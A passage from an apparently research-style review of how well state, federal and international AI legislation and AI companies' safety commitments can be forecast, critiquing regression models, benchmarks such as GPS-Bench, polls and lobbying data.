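The inflation result is based on only six values of inflation, although it looks like the firmest result in the table. The model uses national inflation, so all 50 states have the same value in a given year, and the data cover 2017 to 2022. Inflation was low in the first four years, at roughly 1% to 2.5%, and high in the last two, with a peak of 6.2% in the dataset. The weight on inflation therefore mostly measures whether adoption in 2021 and 2022 fell short of the trend from earlier years.

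Any other factor that distinguished those two years would produce the same result. The data stop on 26 August 2022, before California's governor usually acts on many of the year's bills, so the year with the highest inflation may be missing some laws. In the first-law version, the states most inclined to pass AI laws had also already dropped out of the data. The published standard errors account for similarities between a state's rows in different years, but not for events that affect every state in the same year.

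Researchers often account for such events by giving each year its own constant, but that isn't possible here because the constants would completely absorb inflation. The model instead uses a straight-line time trend, which can't capture a one-year disruption like the pandemic.

This also weakens the result for unemployment. The highest rates in the data come from 2020, when many legislatures suspended or shortened their sessions. Nevada's unemployment averaged around 13% that year, among the highest of any state. But MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a page from a firm that tracks state bills, lists Nevada among four states that hold only one regular session every two years, and 2020 was an off year. Nevada's zero for 2020 may therefore be unrelated to its lawmakers' views on AI and jobs. Whether a legislature is due to meet might be a better predictor than unemployment,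 and a forecaster would know it years ahead.

### What states did after 2022

Legislators have since passed far more AI laws, although trackers define an AI law differently. The figures below for 2023 to 2025 come from MultiState, including its report *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives a lower count of laws for 2025. For 2026, the number of bills comes from Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), and the number of laws comes from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026).

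| Period | Bills | Laws | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to August 2022 | 181 | 27 | Parinandi and colleagues |
| 2023 | under 200 | – | MultiState |
| 2024 | over 600 | 99 | MultiState |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | MultiState |
| 2025 | over 1,000 | about 100, in 38 states | Jamison and Palacios Figueroa |
| 2026 session | over 1,500 | over 100 by 1 July, in more than half the states | Engine (bills), Brennen (laws) |

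The share of bills that become law has changed much less than the number of bills. It was 15% in the data for 2018 to 2022, about 16% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. Two university counts fall in the same range. VCU (Virginia Commonwealth University) found that 142 of nearly 900 bills passed between 2019 and 2024, and UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports 175 laws from 1,116 bills between 2020 and 2025. A forecaster could estimate the year's total by multiplying the number of bills by last year's success rate. For 2025 this would have given almost 200 laws, over a third more than the actual 144.

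Data from after 2022 don't clearly show whether the signs from 2018 to 2022 hold up. Inflation fell and adoptions rose, as the model would predict, but ChatGPT also came out in November 2022, and public attention to AI grew enormously. National unemployment rose from about 3.6% in 2022 to a little over 4% in 2025, which should have slowed adoption a little. A handful of yearly national figures can't separate these influences any better than the original six could.

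The repeat-law version predicts a very large change between 2022 and 2025. Three more years add 3 × 1.69, or about 5.1, to z, the sum in the logistic formula. A fall in inflation from 6.2% to about 2.7% adds another 4.6, and a half-point rise in unemployment subtracts 0.5. The total is 9.2, which multiplies the odds of adoption by almost 10,000. A state with a 1% chance of adopting an AI law in 2022 would have had a 99% chance in 2025.

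Thirty-eight states enacted AI laws that year. A forecast of 99% for every state would have had a Brier score of 0.235, hardly better than the 0.25 from giving every state 50%. The model correctly predicted that adoptions would rise, but its forecasts would have been far too confident. Extending a straight-line trend fitted to six years of rapid growth produces this overconfidence.

The model might still usefully rank states by how likely they are to act, but nobody seems to have published a test of this. Party control no longer separates the states that pass some AI law from those that don't. A Brookings Institution team counts 23 states as leaning Democratic, and 38 states enacted AI laws in 2025, so by that count at least 15 of the 38 lean Republican.

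Few states are also left that could adopt a first AI law. UC Davis counts at least 40 states with one or more AI laws by 2025, which leaves at most ten without any. Forecasters now need to predict narrower outcomes, such as whether a state restricts deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Of the 144 laws that MultiState counts for 2025, 67 restrict deepfakes, and only 28 include requirements for private companies. The kind of law matters because worry about jobs could plausibly hold back a law on automated hiring, but has little reason to affect a law against fake sexual images.

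### Newer studies of the states

The Brookings team's two studies of the 2025 sessions use qualitative comparative analysis, which scores each state as high or low on several conditions and looks for combinations shared by states with the same outcome. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (2026), Denford, Dawson and colleagues find two combinations that go with introducing many AI bills. One is a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and the other is high income with a Democratic governor.

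The patterns for passing bills differ from those for introducing them. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), the team's second study, covers 386 bills and reports that bills fail more often in richer and better-educated states. Four conditions are associated with failure: high income combined with a Democratic-leaning electorate, a weak business environment, a workforce with few technical skills, and a Democratic governor in a Republican-leaning state. Denford and colleagues speculate that technology companies in rich states persuade legislators to stall bills.

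A forecaster would therefore expect higher income to go with more bills but perhaps with a smaller share of them passing. Parinandi and colleagues found no association between income and adoption, possibly because the two effects partly cancel out.

Passage rates also varied widely by subject. As of 20 October 2025, states had passed 38.6% of the bills classed as "responsible governance", such as rules for the government's own operations, and 15.5% of those on transparency and trust. Most of the bills were still active at that date, so these percentages could change.

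Patterns are easy to find with this method. Six high-or-low conditions can combine in 64 ways, more than the number of states, so some combinations describe only a state or two. Neither study checks its combinations on other years. Denford and colleagues plan to repeat the analysis once the 2026 sessions end. That would be an out-of-sample test if they keep the 2025 combinations fixed.

Another possible indicator is whether a state has set up a committee to study AI. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states with such committees and cites research that found these states more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committee may help produce the law, or both may reflect an existing interest in AI. In either case, a committee could help forecast a law if it was set up first.

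Researchers are also looking for better measures of influence between states than a shared border, since a legislator in Colorado may copy California without looking at neighboring Wyoming. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) traces which sources state education guidelines cite, including other states' documents. Citations can show where a document's ideas came from, but they appear only after a state has acted. To forecast which state will act next, we would need to know which states each one usually copies.

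Parinandi and colleagues found that votes on AI bills became more partisan between 2019 and 2022. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) examines how issues that at first appeared bipartisan come to divide the parties. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers harmful to US leadership in AI. A model fitted to data from 2018–2022 has no indicator for that threat. States still passed more than 100 AI laws in the first half of 2026, so the threat has evidently not stopped them, though we don't know how many they would have passed without it.

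### From state laws to federal law

Some policies become national after enough states have adopted them. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) tries to predict which state policies would become national, using 170 policies that began in the states. Of these, 81 (48%) became national through Congress, the courts or the president.

They first tried to predict whether a policy would become national, using 40 yes-or-no indicators such as its subject, its era and the wealth of the first state to adopt it. They fitted a logistic regression to three quarters of the policies and tested it on the rest, over many random splits. The model was right 57.3% of the time on average, compared with 52.3% for always answering "no". On 170 policies, that is about eight or nine more correct answers.

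Even this small gain may be partly illusory. Connor and Clauset note that health policies since 1980 account for much of what the model learned. Nine of the 14 health policies became national, five through the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and four through a 1996 law on health insurance and privacy. With random splits, the model could train on some provisions of an act and then score well by predicting the others.

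Next, they tried to predict how many states would adopt a policy before the federal government acted. The average was about 25, but the numbers were spread almost evenly between 1 and 50. Guessing the average every time was more accurate than using their fitted models.

Finally, they tried to predict *when* a policy would become national, using a logistic growth curve:

P(t) = P₀e^(rt) / (1 + P₀(e^(rt) − 1))

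P(t) is the share of states that have adopted the policy t years after the first one, P₀ is the starting share (normally 1/50), and r is the growth rate. The curve rises slowly, speeds up, and levels off as it approaches all 50 states. Each year, P/(1 − P) grows by a factor of e^r. If r is 0.5, this factor is 1.65, and the policy reaches half the states after about eight years.

Connor and Clauset estimate r from the dates of the first few adoptions. They repeat the estimate 1,000 times, each time resampling the dates and shifting them by random amounts, typically about a year. For each run, they also randomly draw the number of states needed for federal action from past policies. The runs produce a range of possible years.

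The paper backtests the method on two policies. For same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court legalized nationwide in 2015, a forecast based on the first five states put 39% of the probability within two years of the correct date. With ten states, this rose to 44%. For controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine, which became national in 2006, the share was 39% with five states but only 26% with ten, because 15 more states then acted almost at once. The paper calls the method very accurate but doesn't compare it with a simple baseline, such as the average wait between the first state law and federal action. It also tests the method only on policies that became national. The method's curve always reaches the required number of states eventually, but more than half the policies in the paper's data had not become national.

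They also published two real forecasts in 2018. The median date for federal legalization of recreational marijuana was 2023. The median date for a federal "stand your ground" law, which would let people use deadly force in self-defence without first trying to retreat, was also 2023 when they used data from all 25 states that had acted. Neither had happened by the end of 2025. The forecasts gave each policy roughly a 30% chance of taking until 2028 or later, so this isn't a decisive failure, but the record so far is no better than the backtests suggested.

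The method's date for a federal law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, depends heavily on how many states act in 2026. California and New York both passed laws in 2025 that require developers of such models to prepare and share safety reports. If we count Illinois as a third state by the end of 2026, P/(1 − P) grows from 2/48 to 3/47 in a year, a factor of 1.53, and the curve reaches 25 states in mid-2033. If a fourth state also acts in 2026, the curve reaches 25 states in early 2030. If no state acts, the estimated growth is zero and the curve never reaches 25.

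The required number of states is also uncertain, and past policies give little reason to prefer 13 or 37. With three states by the end of 2026, the curve reaches 13 around the end of 2030 and 37 around the end of 2035. Three laws are too few to fit the curve, and resampling doesn't solve the problem, since one resample in nine contains the same state three times.

Frontier laws may also differ from the policies in the 2018 study because passing state laws could lead the federal government to override them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but efforts to limit state laws have continued. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker national standard, a forecaster would have to decide whether to count the policy as having become national. Connor and Clauset treat all federal actions as equivalent, which works less well when the states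 and the federal government disagree about the policy.

### Comparing countries

There is much less evidence on which countries adopt AI laws. *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy* (McIlvaney, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, tested whether a country's level of democracy predicts how many AI policies it has. It used data on 69 countries from an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) database, which sorts policies into governance, guidance and regulation, financial support, and other measures to help AI develop.

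None of the associations was statistically significant. More democratic countries tended to have fewer policies on financial support and on guidance and regulation, but McIlvaney treats these patterns as exploratory. With 69 countries, a simple correlation is significant only if it is stronger than about 0.24, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected.

Existing theories don't settle whether democracies are likely to regulate AI more or less than authoritarian countries. McIlvaney cites one study in which less democratic developing countries designed AI policies with fewer regulatory barriers, to speed up research. Other scholars argue that governments such as China's and Russia's want tight control over AI and also use it to stay in power. An authoritarian government could want both faster research and tight control, and would then regulate chatbots' answers about politics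 while leaving most industrial uses alone.

The outcome, a count of policies, is also a poor measure of which countries pass AI laws because it gives a research grant the same weight as a binding law. A country with one comprehensive statute can therefore score below a country with ten strategy documents. Forecasting laws would require a table with one row per country and year, like the one for the states, and a separate outcome for binding laws.

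A table of which countries have adopted AI laws, and when, would contain few independent events. South Korea passed a broad AI law in 2024 and Japan passed a much lighter one in 2025. The EU's AI Act applies in all 27 member states, so the table could record 27 adoptions in 2024. In a model fitted to that table, wealth, democracy and having neighbours with AI laws would probably all predict adoption, even though most of the evidence came from one EU negotiation.

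## Whether a particular AI bill becomes law

A model of which states adopt AI laws estimates the chance that a state will pass one, but not which bill will pass. To forecast a single bill, we need indicators that differ between bills, such as who sponsored the bill, what it contains, how worried the public is about the problem it addresses and how much it would cost companies.

### Sponsors, committees and text

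The largest test of such indicators covers every kind of bill in the US Congress. In *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model*, Nay (2016) forecast whether each of 68,863 bills introduced between 2001 and 2015 would become law. Congress enacted 2,513 of them, or 3.6%. For each two-year Congress, Nay trained the models only on earlier Congresses and then forecast every bill, giving seven out-of-sample tests.

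One version of the model used 13 facts about each bill, including the share of the chamber that belongs to the sponsor's party, the sponsor's years in Congress and position on the relevant committee, the number of cosponsors, and the bill's subject and length.

Another version used only the text. Nay trained one small language model on past bills that Congress had enacted and another on past bills that had failed. The program then calculates how probable each sentence of a new bill is under each model and applies Bayes' rule:

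P(enacted | sentence) = r × E / (r × E + (1 − r) × F)

Here r is the chamber's past enactment rate, E is the probability of the sentence under the model of enacted bills, and F is its probability under the model of failed bills. If r is 4% and E is five times F, the formula gives 0.20/(0.20 + 0.96), or 17%. The bill's forecast is the average over all its sentences.

The table gives two scores for each version. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen enacted bill a higher probability than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

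| Information used | At introduction: AUC | Brier | Latest version: AUC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber's past enactment rate | 0.58 | 0.035 | 0.58 | 0.035 |
| Text only | 0.76 | 0.035 | 0.93 | 0.027 |
| Facts about the bill only | 0.83 | 0.031 | 0.87 | 0.028 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.029 | 0.96 | 0.021 |

When a bill is introduced, a forecast from the 13 facts has a Brier score 11% lower than the base rate's, and adding the bill's text makes it 17% lower. A forecast from the text alone helps to rank bills, but its Brier score is no better than the base rate's. The sponsor's party is one of the strongest signals at this stage, and a bill has a much better chance if its sponsor belongs to the majority.

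The scores for the latest version are far better, but forecasting from that version is easier. Of the bills in the test, 87% never got a second version because they never advanced. A bill with a revised text has usually made progress already, and the latest text of an enacted bill may date from shortly before it passed. A forecaster following a bill through Congress can use this information, but it isn't available on the day the bill is introduced.

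The Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, shows how much a bill can change. It was introduced as a short bill on housing taxes for service members, and Congress later replaced its contents with the 906-page health law. Nay's model gave the bill a 23% chance of becoming law at introduction and 60% on the latest text, compared with a base rate of 5%. The 23% was therefore a forecast for a bill number whose text at the time had nothing to do with health reform. Nay notes that a failed bill's text can also pass inside another bill, and that this is especially common for tax bills, which have some of the lowest forecasts in the model.

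An AI forecaster could use this model but could hardly fit a new one to AI bills alone. Congress has enacted only 14 of them, enough for one indicator under the guideline of ten events per predictor. Fitting the model to all bills avoids this problem but assumes that an AI bill is about as likely to become law as other bills with the same sponsor and committee. If the 17% improvement carried over, the Brier score on AI bills would fall from 0.024 to about 0.020, though nearly all the individual forecasts would still be low.

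### Why the country predicts so well

GPS-Bench, the source of the count of 14 laws, also tests forecasts of AI policies. Le and colleagues collected 1,233 bills, laws and other official measures from many countries. They used policies from before 2024 only for training and tested on later ones. Their main forecaster was GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, which they chose because its training data supposedly ends in September 2021. They scored the forecasts by balanced accuracy.

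| Information used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction only | 0.86 |
| The bill | 0.80 |
| The bill and dated events that preceded it | 0.89 |
| The bill and a simulated debate among affected parties | 0.96 (contaminated) |

A simple rule based only on the jurisdiction, meaning the country or other authority behind the policy, did better than a language model that had information on the bill itself. This is mostly because of how researchers can collect such policies. The US Congress publishes every bill, including the thousands that die in committee, while databases of other countries' policies mostly list measures that governments have put in place. A sample that combines the two will therefore contain many American failures and many foreign successes.

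Suppose a sample contains 100 US federal bills, of which 10 passed, and 100 measures from elsewhere, of which 80 passed (these numbers are invented). A forecaster who answers "no" for every US bill and "yes" for everything else gets 80 of the 90 successes and 90 of the 110 failures right, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Within either group, the forecaster gives the same answer every time, so the balanced accuracy is 0.5. The rule would not help someone who wants to know which of two bills in Congress is more likely to pass.

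Le and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and one of their tests avoids it by using only US bills. Three language models forecast 329 of these bills from their titles and had balanced accuracies of 0.51, 0.55 and 0.55, barely better than the 0.50 from always answering "no". Titles may still be useful, because the models had to answer yes or no. A forecaster who gives a bill a 20% chance should answer "no", even though 20% is eight times the base rate. Asking for probabilities would have shown whether the models could rank the bills by how likely they were to become law.

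Including prior events raised the score from 0.80 to 0.89, only 0.03 above the jurisdiction rule. Le and colleagues suggest that events help because they capture political timing and pressure. This is plausible, since a scandal or an accident often prompts a law. But the list of events may also reflect hindsight, because it comes partly from reports and expert analyses, and experts write more about measures that succeed. In an earlier version of a related test, the team required documented prior events for every bill. This removed the only recent failure from the sample, because nobody had published an analysis of it.

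### When the model already knows the answer

Le and colleagues label the 0.96 score as contaminated and keep it only as an upper bound. The simulated debate may well have helped, but a model already given text about the outcome can score just as well without forecasting.

Some of the leakage came from the bill summaries. The team removed words such as "enacted" and "vetoed" from them, but reports that they still revealed the outcome for most US bills. A summary may, for instance, describe a duty as already in force. The test on 329 US bills therefore used only titles. Because the benchmark's standard input includes a summary, there is also some doubt about the 0.80 and 0.89 figures.

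The rest came from what the models had learned in training. The team asked three language models directly about six outcomes from 2023 or later. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, got all six right. GPT-3.5 got four right, although its training data was supposed to end in 2021. The data may have included some later material, or some of the answers may have been easy to guess. Qwen3 4B, a small model, got only one right, yet it reproduced many later events when asked in another way. A model that fails a few direct questions may therefore still have learned the outcomes in training.

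The obvious remedy is to test only on policies newer than the model, but the shortage of confirmed failures described earlier makes this difficult. For a model whose knowledge ends in January 2025, Le and colleagues found 87 newer bills in their main register. Only 19 had both a known outcome and documented prior events, and 18 of those had passed. For a model whose knowledge ends in January 2026, only one usable bill remained.

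The team could confirm only three bills that had recently failed. Even if the test included all three, they would determine half of the balanced accuracy score, and one more correct answer among them would raise it by 0.17. The team rightly decided not to report a main result based on so few cases.

The 68 pending forecasts, which the team will score after Congress adjourns in January 2027, avoid leakage but may include too few successes to be informative. If the measures pass at the 2.5% rate of earlier AI bills in Congress, we would expect one or two successes, and there is an 18% chance that none will pass. Balanced accuracy would then be impossible to calculate. A Brier score would still work, but with so few successes, it could hardly distinguish a good model from one that gives every bill a 2% chance of passing.

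For future tests, the team proposes giving the model each policy in three forms: the original, one without any hint of the outcome, and one with names replaced by generic descriptions. If the forecasts are much worse without the names, the model was probably relying on memory.

### Forty-eight decisions and a cast of agents

An appendix to GPS-Bench describes an earlier pilot that predicted policy decisions from political incentives. Le and colleagues include the pilot as background and no longer present its scores as current results, but it is closer than their main test to forecasting AI decisions from a few indicators.

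In the pilot, a language model plays politicians, voters, AI companies, security agencies and researchers. Each weighs re-election, party success, the economy, national security and AI safety, with safety usually a minor concern. Each gives its position on the measure, from −2 to +2, and how much it cares about AI at the time. Another agent plays the government, gives more weight to groups with more electoral power, and estimates the probability that the measure is adopted. These inputs resemble the positions, power and interest in the EU bargaining model, except that a language model supplies the values and combines them by judgment.

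The team tested this on 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025. The forecasts were right in 37 cases (77%), with a Brier score of 0.11. They were right in 18 of the 19 cases with clear incentives (95%) and 19 of the 29 hard cases (66%). If the team sorted the cases after learning the outcomes, some may look clear only because they turned out as expected.

The scoring was also lenient. Measures that were still pending or only partly adopted counted as half a success, and any forecast for them between 25% and 75% counted as correct. For example, the agents gave 72% to a national AI law that had passed only one chamber, and this was scored as correct. Six of the 28 cases listed in the paper were pending or partly adopted. A forecaster who answered 50% every time would get a perfect score on those six and 0.25 on each of the others, for an average of about 0.20. The pilot's 0.11 is clearly better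 than that, but by less than a comparison with the usual 0.25 would suggest.

It is harder to tell how much the agents remembered. The team described the cases neutrally and without names, but one is a bill on safety tests and liability for advanced models in a state that is an "AI hub". Anyone who follows the subject will recognise this as SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. The paper's label for another case mentions that the government fell partway through the session, which would have almost given away the outcome if the agents saw it.

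Le and colleagues ran several checks for this:

- A different model reworded the descriptions twice. Accuracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across the three wordings, and only four forecasts switched between yes and no.
- The agents forecast eight measures in invented countries, where the team had decided in advance what the right answer should be. They got all eight right.
- The team reversed the incentives in five real cases, and all five forecasts reversed too. A vetoed licensing bill rose to 82% when the description placed it a week after a catastrophic AI attack.

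The checks show that the agents respond to incentives as the team expects, but not that real legislatures respond that way, because the team used its own theory to decide the right answers in the invented cases. The checks also don't rule out memory in the real cases, since a model could have recalled some outcomes and worked out others.

The team then ran the model on 17 decisions from 2022 to 2025 in sequence, with public concern about AI rising from 0.41 to 0.80 over the period, and it got 15 right. Le and colleagues conclude only that linking the decisions did not reduce accuracy. The result also depended on including the kind of institution making each decision, such as a president acting alone or an authoritarian government, as an input to the model. If the team added this input after seeing earlier misses, some of the model's accuracy is due to hindsight.

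The agents also forecast two hypothetical measures under different conditions. One would require a licence to train the most capable models, and the other would only require companies to report large training runs.

| Condition | Licence | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 8% | 18% |
| After an attack on the power grid | 82% | 82% |
| High unemployment that people blame on AI | 72% | 72% |
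| Shrinking economy, with AI seen as a source of growth | 8% | 72% |
| Before an election | 18% | 62% |

The agents' forecasts make adoption much more likely when unemployment is high, though Le and colleagues say that the percentages are scenario estimates and only the direction of the changes matters. But in Parinandi and colleagues' data on US states, higher unemployment went with fewer AI laws. Both could be right, because hardly anyone blamed AI for unemployment in 2020. The share of people who blame AI for job losses might be the useful indicator, and a model that used the unemployment rate alone could predict an effect in the wrong direction.

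### Public concern and industry cost

The pilot also contains a much simpler rule, which predicts that governments will adopt a measure if public concern about the problem is high and the cost to industry is low, and that they won't if concern is low and the cost is high. Le and colleagues applied it to eleven measures. The table shows their inputs, with concern on a scale from 0 to 1, where they count 0.6 or more as high.

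| Measure | Public concern | Industry cost | Rule's forecast | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or labelling of election deepfakes | 0.85 | low | yes | yes |
| Ban on AI voices in robocalls | 0.80 | low | yes | yes |
| Ban on non-consensual AI imagery | 0.85 | low | yes | yes |
| State law against AI discrimination | 0.55 | medium | none | yes |
| Executive order on AI safety | 0.50 | medium | none | yes |
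| Making voluntary company commitments binding | 0.50 | low | none | no |
| Binding transparency duties for general-purpose AI | 0.50 | high | no | yes |
| Licences and liability for frontier models | 0.40 | high | no | no |
| Comprehensive federal AI law | 0.50 | high | no | no |
| Binding frontier law in a pro-innovation country | 0.40 | high | no | no |
| Ban on facial recognition | 0.53 | high | no | no |

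Governments adopted all three favoured measures and rejected four of the five unfavoured ones. They adopted the fifth, the transparency duties, which came from what the paper calls a "regulatory union". The rule was therefore right on seven of the eight measures it covers. It does not cover the other three.

Industry cost alone would predict outcomes just as well. A forecaster who predicts "no" for high-cost measures and "yes" for all others gets nine of the eleven right. Predicting "yes" only when public concern is high gets eight right, because governments also adopted three measures with middling concern. Requiring both high concern and a low or medium cost also gets eight right, so adding concern to cost makes the forecasts slightly worse in this sample.

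Hindsight could also have affected the inputs. The team rated industry cost for each measure after the decisions, and it is easy to remember a law that failed as expensive. Concern is more objective, since Le and colleagues took it from surveys, but these were published in 2024 and 2025, after governments had decided on some of the measures. The team also had to choose values from the survey results. For concern about deepfakes, the paper gives a range of 66% to 87%, and the team entered 0.85.

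Even some outcomes depend on interpretation. For example, the team counts the voluntary commitments as a failure because they never became binding, but elsewhere in the same appendix it gives voluntary commitments an 85% chance of adoption because companies readily sign them.

All three favoured measures restrict fake voices or images, so the result may only show that laws against deepfakes pass. That fits the state laws of 2025, almost half of which restrict deepfakes. But a rule for policy ideas can't forecast whether a particular bill will pass, because it would predict "yes" for every bill banning election deepfakes, and such bills have passed in several states and failed in others. Other general features of policies don't seem to help much either. When Connor and Clauset replaced their logistic regression with a more flexible model using the same 40 features, its accuracy was only 52%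 to 61% in nine out of ten trials.

To test the rule properly, several people would have to rate how much new bills would cost the industry, as the bills are introduced. If the raters disagreed widely, that would show that industry cost is a poor indicator.

### Voters, the affluent and lobbyists

The idea that governments respond to public concern and industry cost is much older in political science. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) concluded that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent influence on US policy, while average citizens have little or none. The study examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed policy change, and recorded whether the change happened within four years. Its indicators were support among middle-income respondents, support among affluent respondents and the positions of 43 powerful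 interest groups.

They combined the interest groups' positions into an index:

alignment = ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

Groups that only somewhat support or oppose a bill count as half. If three groups support an AI bill and eleven oppose it, the index is ln 4 − ln 12, or about −1.1. The logarithm makes the first few opponents matter more than later ones.

A change happened about 18% of the time when one in five affluent respondents supported it, and about 45% of the time when four in five did. But all three indicators together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, so they would be only modestly useful for forecasting individual decisions.

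Critics mostly dispute the conclusion about average citizens. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. Where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time. Other critics argue that the statistical method can't reliably separate the influence of two groups whose opinions are so similar. Gilens and Page later accepted on the Election Law Blog that some of the criticism was sensible.

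This dispute matters less for forecasting than for democratic theory. If two groups nearly always agree, a forecaster can use either group's opinion and lose little by dropping the other. A bigger problem is that these data only include proposals prominent enough for a national survey, and most AI bills never appear in one.

Organised interests are easier to observe, at least in Washington. Lobbyists there must report every quarter what they spent and which bills they worked on. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in US politics, counted 648 companies that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. But lobbyists don't have to disclose whether a company supports or opposes a bill, or how much they spent on each one. They can also file up to 20 days after the quarter ends, so a forecaster may wait more than three months to learn of a meeting.

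Even the direction of the relationship between lobbying spending and passage is uncertain. Companies have little reason to fight a bill that is bound to die in committee, so they probably spend most on bills with a real chance. A model fitted to past spending might then find that heavy lobbying predicts passage, even if all the money was spent opposing the bills and made them less likely to pass. Forecasters could still use that pattern, as long as they don't mistake it for the effect of lobbying. An index of which groups support and oppose each bill would probably be more useful, but someone would have to compile it from testimony and public letters.

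### A poll result that hardly changes

Polls tend to find strong support for regulating AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found it in all of them. When asked to choose between hypothetical policies, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Who would regulate, and at what level, affected their choices far less.

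Average support was higher in the United States than in Germany, yet the EU's AI Act applies in Germany and the United States has no comparable federal law. Seven countries are too few to establish much, but for this pair, a forecast based on the level of support would have been wrong. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that, of the major approaches they compare, the American one fits public preferences least well, even among Americans.

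Support that is the same for every bill can't help a forecaster distinguish between them. In the logistic formula, it adds the same amount to every z, which is equivalent to changing the constant b₀. Small differences in support are only slightly more useful. In a linear regression with one indicator, the standard error of its weight is roughly

σ / (s × √n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, s the standard deviation of the indicator and n the number of cases. If support varies between states by 2 points instead of 10, we need 25 times as many cases to estimate its weight equally well. Polls would also have trouble detecting such small differences. Lundgren and Tallberg's American sample has 2,012 people, or about 40 per state. With 40 people, the margin of error is around 14 points.

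Support for AI regulation varies more over time. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 elected city, town and county officials in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who wanted the government to regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

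State legislators introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, but according to Hatz and colleagues, only 14 became law. That is 7%, about half the share that passed in the 2018–2022 data. Support for regulation may therefore predict how many bills legislators introduce better than it predicts whether a given bill passes. Two surveys are far too few to test this, particularly since ChatGPT could have caused both the change in opinion and the surge in bills.

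Support for specific policies varies much more. Of the officials in the same study, 80% thought stricter data privacy rules would be beneficial, 52% favoured checking AI hiring tools for bias, and 24% favoured a universal basic income. Based on this evidence, a forecaster could reasonably give a privacy bill a better chance than a basic income bill.

But such questions often leave out the part of a bill that people fight over. The survey found that 76% of the officials supported retraining for workers, but it didn't ask who should pay. Le and colleagues' agents estimated that a law making companies pay for retraining had an 11% chance of passing, mainly because companies would object to the cost.

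Even a well-worded poll usually covers a subject rather than a particular bill. Two deepfake bills in the same state would have the same poll result, even if the chair of the relevant committee sponsored one and a first-term member of the minority sponsored the other.

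## Whether published safety policies predict what AI companies do

A forecaster could use a company's frontier safety framework as a ready-made forecasting model with one indicator. If one of the company's AI models reaches a capability listed in the framework, the forecaster would predict that the company will take the matching safety measure.

### How if-then commitments work

An *if-then commitment* is a pledge to take a stated safety measure if a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) credits Holden Karnofsky with formalising the idea. He argued that such pledges let people prepare for an AI catastrophe without first agreeing on whether one is close.

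OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI pledges to "halt further development" of such a model until the company specifies safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard".

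To turn this clause into a forecast, we need four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events happening. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a model reaches the threshold this year, an 80% chance that OpenAI then declares it Critical, a 70% chance that the clause is still in force by then, and a 90% chance that OpenAI follows it. The chance of a halt under the clause is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 25%, compared with 50% if we took the policy literally.

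Outsiders have little evidence for estimating the second probability, because OpenAI decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. An internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject.

### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met each indicator.

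The average score was 53%, with a standard deviation of 19.5 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest at 13%. So a forecaster who assumed that companies would document everything they had promised would have been right on about half of the 480 company-indicator pairs.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against theft. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Companies also did poorly on paying outsiders to report flaws, at 34%.

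The highest score, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many companies got full marks because they had no audio or image models. The eight that had such models averaged 84%. Similarly, a company can't break an if-then commitment until the condition applies, so years of apparent compliance may only mean that no model has reached the threshold.

Some promises are also easy to keep because companies would have done the same anyway. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. The study has no comparison group of companies that didn't sign, so it can't show how much the commitments changed behaviour.

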